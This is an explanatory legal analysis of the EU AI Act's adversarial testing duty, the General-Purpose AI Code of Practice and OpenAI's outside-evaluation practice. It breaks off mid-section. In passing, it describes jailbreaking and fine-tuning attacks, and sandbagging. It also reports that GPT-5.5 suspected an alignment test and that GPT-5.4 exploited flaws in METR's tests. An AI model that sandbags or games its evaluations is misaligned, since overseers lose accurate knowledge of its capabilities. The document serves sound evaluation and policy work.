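# The EU AI Act's adversarial testing duty and OpenAI's commitments under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

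## The legal duty to test, and what OpenAI signed

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have started to apply in stages since then. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose AI models underneath, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These models can do a wide range of different tasks competently, and other companies can build them into their products. Their providers must generally supply documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find and reduce the risks.

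The Act states the testing duty in half a sentence. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published on 10 July 2025, gives the detail. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said the next day that it would sign. Its obligation to test therefore rests on two texts of unequal legal force, which commentators sometimes confuse.

### Which models, and who answers for them

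The stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the firms and users downstream. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission gives the examples of a model that enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or large, sophisticated cyberattacks, one that escapes human control, or one that makes it possible to strategically distort people's beliefs and behaviour.

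Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria for designation, in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data and the computation used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total.

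According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 112*, a provider should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk under the Commission's guidelines by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no such risk despite meeting the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Computation is only a proxy for danger, so the Act also lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission may also move the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

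OpenAI's models have been in this class from the start. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) included GPT-4 in it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

The duties fall on the "provider". The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, describes this as the entity that develops the model, or that has it developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it is based in the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 public summary of its risk management under the Code, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors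 oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law.

### The duty, phrase by phrase

The first obligation in Article 55 of the EU AI Act is to "perform model evaluation", and the rest of the provision qualifies that phrase. Model evaluation is a broad term for any method of measuring what a model can do, tends to do or causes.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model in line with "standardised protocols and tools" but names none. The Act's annex on documentation accepts "other evaluation methodologies" as an alternative to publicly available protocols, so a provider probably does not break the law by devising its own test when no common one exists. It must still follow a method that it can describe afterwards.

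The protocols must also reflect "the state of the art", so the duty changes as testing methods improve. Tests that satisfied Article 55 in August 2025 may well fall short of it now, even though the wording is the same. Much of the Code's practical use comes from this phrase, because a provider reading the Act alone would have to guess what the state of the art is.

Article 55 says that model evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This is the only kind of evaluation the article singles out, and a provider cannot meet the duty with question sets alone, however good the scores. The provider must also document the testing, so a company that attacked its model for a month without keeping a proper record would have met only half of the requirement.

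Annex XI of the EU AI Act sets out what the documentation must contain. The provider has to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria, metrics and its method for identifying limitations. "Where applicable", it must also describe in detail its measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)" and how it adapted the model, such as through alignment and fine-tuning. Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for all systemic-risk models, so "where applicable" is hard to read as an exemption for them. The more natural reading is that a provider describes whichever kind of testing it did. The AI Office can request the documentation. Confidentiality rules protect what officials obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets, and the article does not oblige a provider to publish its tests.

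Adversarial testing must be done "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Provoking a chatbot into rudeness is adversarial, but it would count for little here because it has little to do with large-scale harm. The testing must also help reduce the risks it identifies. Article 55 further requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

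Article 55 does not say who must do the testing. The EU AI Act comes closest to an answer in Recital 114, part of the preamble, which guides the reading of the articles but imposes no duties. The recital calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Because it allows either kind of testing, OpenAI could comply with the Act by testing its models entirely with its own staff, provided the work was good enough. The expectation that independent outsiders will normally take part comes from the Code.

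### Adversarial testing and the terms around it

Writers on AI safety use several related terms loosely, but the differences between them have legal consequences. Model evaluation covers everything from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to what CSET calls human uplift studies. An uplift study need not be adversarial, and might compare how far novices get in a dangerous laboratory task with and without the model's help.

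Adversarial testing is testing intended to make the model fail. In a description of its practices on the OECD's website, OpenAI uses the term to cover both experts who try to exploit the model in harmful ways and experts who probe it for unexpected or unwanted behaviour. A tester who gives a model contradictory instructions to see whether its safeguards fail is doing the second, without pretending to be anyone in particular.

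Red teaming, in which people or programs play the part of an attacker or misuser, is narrower than adversarial testing, and Annex XI of the Act mentions it as an example. In a paper for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI reported that external red-teamers tested GPT-4 before its public release. They tested whether the model would help develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, whether it raised cyber risk, what risks came from its use of tools, and whether it could replicate itself.

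Penetration testers attack the company's computer systems, for instance by trying to reach the stored parameters of an unreleased model, and need not prompt the model itself. This testing falls under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the Code puts it under a separate commitment on security. The two kinds of testing are easy to confuse because OpenAI lists "red teaming" next to penetration testing among the checks on its security controls, but elsewhere in the same document uses the term for experts testing a model. A red-team exercise against OpenAI's servers would not count toward the duty to test the model adversarially.

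### What the Code is in law

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter that deals with adversarial testing, Safety and Security, concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk.

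Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider that signs "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A signatory that departs from the Code therefore does not automatically break the Act, but it can no longer point to the Code as evidence of compliance and must demonstrate compliance in the same way as a company that never signed.

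The text of the Act does not support CSET's description of the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", which CSET explained to mean that EU regulators will assume that adherence demonstrates compliance. Article 55(2) uses that phrase only for harmonised standards, and only to the extent that those standards cover the obligations in question. For codes of practice, it says only that providers may rely on them to demonstrate compliance. The first objective of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

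Article 56, which governs codes of practice, does not support the claim. The original EU AI Act had the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", which CSET expected the Commission to do. It is not clear that general validity would have amounted to a presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since replaced the paragraph and removed that power. The Act still provides for a published assessment of whether a code is adequate, which the Commission now makes after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

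Signing the Code still has a practical benefit. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance. But if the AI Office doubted OpenAI's testing, OpenAI could not settle the matter by showing that it had followed the Code.

### OpenAI's statement and its signature

OpenAI published two texts about signing the Code on 11 July 2025. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced OpenAI's "intention to sign", on condition that the AI Board formally approve the current version in its coming assessment. An update to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) announced its "decision to sign", with no condition, and said that OpenAI would use the Code to demonstrate compliance with its obligations under the Act. This promise is the more consequential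 one because it identifies the Code as OpenAI's chosen route under Article 55(2). OpenAI was the second of the leading AI companies to commit, after France's Mistral AI, according to the news service MLex in *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Much of the longer statement covers data centres, education, start-up funds and a campaign for AI infrastructure in Europe. In a brief passage on testing, OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" safety measures it had already pioneered, including its system cards (the reports that accompany major releases) and its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts who "pressure-test our models". OpenAI cited the network as evidence of existing good practice, but did not say that it would meet the Code's requirements for outside evaluators or that it would change to meet them. Any firm commitment OpenAI made on external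 testing therefore comes from signing the Code. OpenAI used much the same language a year later in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), where it said that it had "contributed to and endorsed" the Code and again cited the network.

On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as the civil-society project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board's assessment was a separate document, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert in *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, reported approval by both bodies that same week. The approval met OpenAI's condition, and OpenAI is now on the Commission's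 list of signatories, which gives no signing dates.

Twenty-one companies on the list signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign. It still has the same duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it provides in the EU, and must also show compliance by other means.

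### When the duties began

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers over new models began. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The 2027 deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, which was on the EU market when the Code's chairs cited it in July 2025.

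The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so the classification rules and the duty to test in Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause, and the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the obligations for general-purpose models continue to apply.

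## What the Code asks of outside evaluation

The AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testers, but a provider that signs the Code gives up most of that choice. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, providers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a new model before they release it. The requirement is in an appendix, and how it applies in practice depends on the general evaluation rules before it.

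### The standard for every evaluation

Measure 3.2 requires a signatory to conduct "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations for each systemic risk it has identified. These must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. Red teaming is only one of the example methods listed, alongside benchmarks, human uplift studies and simulations. A signatory could therefore satisfy Measure 3.2 for a particular risk without red teaming, although Article 55 would still require adversarial testing of the model.

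Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for the full risk assessment. A signatory must complete this assessment before it puts a model on the market, and repeat it if the model or its risks later change materially. The lighter checks that a signatory runs during development, such as automated tests, need not meet the standard.

Under Appendix 3.1, evaluations must be rigorous in three respects. Results must be accurate within the test itself, which requires large enough samples and test questions the model did not see in training. They must also be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

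Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario, so a few plain prompts are not enough if the scenario involves experienced hackers. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools and software its users will have, and minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it detects that it is being tested.

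Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on it. The tests must cover adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (extra training that removes them). This requirement is the closest Appendix 3 comes to requiring red teaming.

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. A relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field would be evidence of this. Teams must also have enough computing power, staff and engineering support, relevant information such as past test results, and "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests.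 The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum.

### The requirement and its exemptions

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations for each systemic risk, "in addition to internal model evaluations". A signatory cannot hand all its testing to outsiders any more than it can keep it all in-house. To qualify, an evaluator must:

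- have significant expertise in the risk, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models;
- have appropriate information security, both internally and externally; and
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The signatory must give outside evaluators the access, information, time and other resources that Appendix 3.4 describes. It may not undermine their work by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of their test runs without their express permission.

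The appendix requires outside evaluation, which need not be red teaming. An independent laboratory would meet this requirement by running a rigorous set of biology tasks, even if nobody attacked the model. Red teaming by outside experts might not meet it if the experts depended on the provider or their work fell short of Appendix 3.

One of the two exemptions covers a signatory that fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The signatory may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify what fee or contract terms the signatory has to offer, so it is unclear whether a company could use this exemption after qualified evaluators had turned down its terms. A 20-day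 call followed by 20 days of testing takes 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations, so a company that starts looking only once its model is finished will probably have to delay the release.

The other exemption, for a "similarly safe or safer model", is likely to matter more because companies update their models so often.

### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

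Under Appendix 2, the signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if its provider never assessed it under the Code.

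The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to materialise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference between the models, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

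A hypothetical company put Model A through the whole process in January, with outside evaluators. In April it wants to release Model A.1, which has the same architecture and tools but writes better Polish. Both versions score 61% on a cyberattack benchmark, and on a biology benchmark Model A scored 48% and A.1 scores 47%. The company foresees no new route to harm. It can release A.1 without outside evaluators if it justifies the exemption to the AI Office.

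In September the company finishes Model B, which is much larger and can work unattended for days. B scores 83% on the cyberattack benchmark, and the company can now foresee the model finding a flaw, writing the attack and spreading it without human help. B fails all three conditions for cyber offence, so outside evaluators must test it for that risk. Because the comparison is separate for each risk, the company could still argue that B is no more dangerous than A for biological weapons. It would have to show that B's size and autonomy make no material difference to that risk, which would be hard.

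The version number does not determine whether a model is exempt. If A.1 had also gained the ability to operate a computer, it could have lost the exemption even if its benchmark scores had stayed the same.

A weakness of the test is that Appendix 2 does not make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, until its newest was far more capable than any that outsiders had tested. The benchmark comparison alone would not reveal this accumulated change, though a signatory that read the conditions in good faith would notice it. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

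### Access for researchers after release

Measure 3.5, which is easy to confuse with Appendix 3.5, also concerns independent external evaluators, but it covers monitoring after a model is on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of these evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and both versions' chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before answering) where available. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt here too.

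Evaluators apply for this access, and the signatory must publish its criteria for assessing applications. The signatory may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

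They must also follow the signatory's published vulnerability disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot allow the signatory to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

Appendix 3.5 contains neither the ban on retaliation nor the 30-day limit. An evaluator that tests a model before release may therefore have to negotiate the right to publish its findings, even though they could influence the decision to release the model.

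### What the AI Office learns about the evaluators

For each model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The signatory may overrule its outside evaluators, but Measure 7.2 requires the report to explain how the signatory decided to proceed, including whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision.

Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received. The signatory can instead arrange for external evaluators to send their part directly to the AI Office. If the signatory treats the model as similarly safe or safer, it must show how the model meets the conditions for that classification.

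Under Measure 7.4, the signatory must include any available reports by its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication allow. Including a report does not imply endorsing it. The signatory must also explain its choice of evaluator using the qualification criteria. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify relying on one of the exemptions.

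The AI Office should receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding but need not include the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may see those only after the public has started using the model.

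### The dispute over requiring outsiders

The final text of July 2025 followed drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* drew on three rounds of feedback, but technology industry bodies still saw "serious issues" in it, including "burdensome" external risk assessments, the law firm Slaughter and May reported. The final text kept outside evaluation as the default, subject to the two exemptions.

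The legal argument against the requirement is that the AI Act accepts internal testing, and that a code of practice should help providers meet the Act's duties without adding new ones. If both points are right, the Code should not require outside testing, which the Act leaves optional.

The first premise is mostly right, although the words "as appropriate" in Recital 114 can be read to mean that some models need outside testers. The second premise is weaker, because Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and the Code's drafters could reasonably conclude that this now includes outside testers for the most capable models. The Code is also voluntary, so a provider that wants to test only in-house can decline to sign it.

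The complaint about burden is practical. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) accept that outside evaluation takes staff time and that evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or details useful to attackers. They expect safeguards such as secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements to reduce these risks. The burden also falls on few companies. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

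Partnership on AI welcomed the requirement because evaluators need a broader range of knowledge than one company is likely to have, and because outside assessment makes the public more confident that the results are objective. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders with good access can find dangerous capabilities that a company's own tests missed. The expertise argument is more secure because it holds even if a company's staff are entirely honest. The trust argument works only if the evaluators are independent and can see enough of the model to reach their own conclusions.

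### How much access is enough

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", although several provisions depend on the latter. Appendix 3.5 lists what makes an evaluator adequately qualified, but Measure 3.5 does not indicate what number of evaluators is adequate, and under Appendix 3.4 the adequate level of access depends on the case.

Charnock and colleagues tried to define access more concretely by reviewing published evaluation reports and earlier research, and proposed three levels. Their terms describe how much of a model's inner workings evaluators can see. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access lets them examine its internal calculations.

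| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, chains of thought, a helpful-only version, and the option to switch off safety filters | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, and the probabilities behind each output | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of internal evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
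| AL3, white-box | Also full access to internal activations and gradients | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where release depends on the results |

They match these levels to the three standards in the glossary's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and methods that go beyond it. They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and believe the leading companies can clearly reach AL2 today. They found no case in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model.

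The match is not exact. Measure 3.2 calls for evaluations that are "at least" state-of-the-art, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. If AL1 is only best practice, it seems unlikely to be enough for a major release. The paper suggests using AL1 for minor updates, but the exemption for similarly safe models will often mean that those updates need no outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about the access that companies give evaluators.

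The paper also overstates the appendix by describing the 20 business days as a requirement for most evaluations, when the appendix gives that figure as an example. Even so, some evaluators have had far less time. According to the paper, the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model.

### Who counts as independent

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

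The definition clearly excludes a subsidiary, but it does not define when payment becomes financial dependence. The Code sets no limit on the share of income an evaluator can earn from a signatory, although an evaluator that earns 5% is in a different position from one that earns 80%. It also does not address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

Evaluators have proposed more specific rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside an AI company. It calls for the evaluators' organisations not to be owned or governed by AI companies, to have no other significant business with them, and to refuse any payment that depends on the evaluators' findings.

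The forum also has a broader standard for third-party evaluations, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this standard is full of loopholes. It says that the employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation. This last problem is the hardest to fix with a definition, because it arises whenever a company chooses its own evaluators, as signatories do under Appendix 3.5.

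The Commission has begun to fill the gap. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) of 12 June, the AI Office asked for experts to help it develop independence and qualification requirements for evaluators that providers engage. The requirements would not apply to experts whom the Commission itself appoints to examine a model. On 28 October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a full legal analysis with a practical checklist for Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission's closest equivalent for outside evaluation is a workshop report.

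The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that experts from 19 organisations discussed the AI Office's proposal on 15 July and that the report followed on 21 October. The AI Office wants to develop a system to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Participants asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, which the glossary leaves vague. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change. The report could still affect how the chapter is interpreted, because signatories accept that the chapter should be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. However, it is uncertain whether a workshop report counts as guidance.

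The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announced another workshop, for January 2027, on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office has asked who should grade such evaluators, whether they need cooling-off periods, and on what grounds and for how long a provider might delay publication of their findings.

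## How OpenAI's policy and red teaming compare with the Code

OpenAI promises less outside evaluation in its written policy than the Code requires, but its practice comes closer. Outsiders tested GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release, in several cases with safeguards switched off. The main doubts are about how much time testers get and how much control OpenAI has over what they publish.

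### The written policy

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has one paragraph on outside experts. It states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them to help assess systemic risk or judge whether safeguards are sufficient. This input may include independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards on models near a new risk tier, and opinions for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The framework therefore doesn't require OpenAI to use outside evaluators, but under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories "will ensure" that independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless an exemption applies.

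The framework is only a public summary, and the full, unredacted version that the AI Office receives may contain a firmer commitment. Some of the input mentioned in the paragraph, such as opinions for the Safety Advisory Group, is also optional under the Code. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists expert red teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

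This makes the wording easier to understand, but a summary should leave out detail without weakening the commitment, and "may" is weaker than "will". OpenAI could have written "will, unless an exemption applies" in the same space. Its obligation as a signatory is unchanged, but the public cannot use the framework to check whether OpenAI is meeting it. OpenAI does promise to assess the framework at least once a year and to fix any failure to adhere to the Code.

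### Harmful manipulation

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework covers all four. For the first three, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and defines three tiers of capability. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI believes that measures such as monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than evaluating the model beforehand.

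This argument has some merit, because the harm from an influence operation depends on how many accounts it runs and whom it reaches, and a tester cannot learn either by prompting an unreleased model. It supports adding monitoring, but the Code also requires evaluation. Before release, researchers can measure how far a model shifts volunteers' opinions, or whether it will write for a network of fake personas. OpenAI's best defence is that the field is young, so "state-of-the-art" evaluation may not yet require much, but that would only justify keeping the tests modest, not omitting them.

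The gap probably exists because the new framework draws on OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework on 28 May, it called the older one "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and do not include harmful manipulation.

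### Who tests OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of third-party assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which outside organisations use their own methods to assess a capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities evaluated this way included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

In methodology reviews, outsiders check OpenAI's own experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company then spent several weeks collecting outside criticism of its methods and results, and gave reasons when it rejected a recommendation. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the big laboratories could have run these experiments.

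The third kind is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer structured surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried biological scenarios on a helpful-only version and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI lists red teaming separately from all three. It founded its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 with a public call for experts. It sought people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and promised to pay them for each project. It warned that non-disclosure agreements often covered the work, and that a member might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI cited the network in July 2026 without giving its size or naming any recent project.

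Government institutes also test OpenAI's models, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says its work with the two institutes led to "concrete improvements in our systems".

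| Kind of testing | Access | Publication | Fit with Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Early versions, with and without safeguards; written reasoning for some testers | Evaluators may publish if OpenAI approves | Good, if they have enough time |
| Methodology review | OpenAI's methods and results | OpenAI reports which advice it took | Poor alone, because reviewers do not test the model themselves |
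| Expert probing | Sometimes a helpful-only version | OpenAI summarises it in system cards | Partial, because OpenAI structures the exercise |
| Red Teaming Network | Depends on the project | Often confidential | Partial at best |
| Government institutes | Early versions and launch candidates, sometimes with safeguards off | AISI publishes its own reports | Good, with no obvious financial dependence |

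### Access and control over publication

By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, biology and cybersecurity testers received versions with and without safeguards, and several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI says it applies strict security measures to sensitive access, which fits the Code's requirement that evaluators have appropriate information security.

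OpenAI also offered not to retain testers' data "where needed", whereas the Code makes the evaluator's permission the starting point.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test that shows the value of reading a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed this. Apollo and METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, have had access to reasoning since GPT-5.

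The playbook deals mostly with test quality. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which tools and computing budget the model had and how they checked for cheating. This advice closely matches the Code's standards on rigour and elicitation. As an example, OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI does not discuss how many days evaluators should have, what makes them independent or when they may publish.

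OpenAI's contracts with assessors give it considerable control over publication, according to excerpts it has published. Under one excerpt, assessors must get written approval before they publish, and work they produce using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. That definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots", so results from a helpful-only version may remain confidential after the ordinary model is released, even though they are often the best evidence of what the model can do. Under another excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets.

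OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published. Appendix 3.5 does not forbid this kind of approval, because the Code's 30-day limit on delaying publication covers only testing after release. OpenAI would also find it hard to cite its contracts with evaluators as a reason to keep their reports from the AI Office, because it can waive the confidentiality they owe it.

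Neither the framework nor the November 2025 post contains criteria for selecting evaluators, though the Code requires a signatory to publish such criteria only for access after release.

Under its framework, OpenAI is to prepare a Model Report for each covered model and include details of the assessment in system cards or other launch reports. The Code calls for a public summary of a Model Report only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and a detailed system card may be enough to meet that provision.

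### Is a Red Teaming Network member independent?

To count as independent under the Code, an individual or organisation must not depend on the signatory, and the signatory must not control the conclusions.

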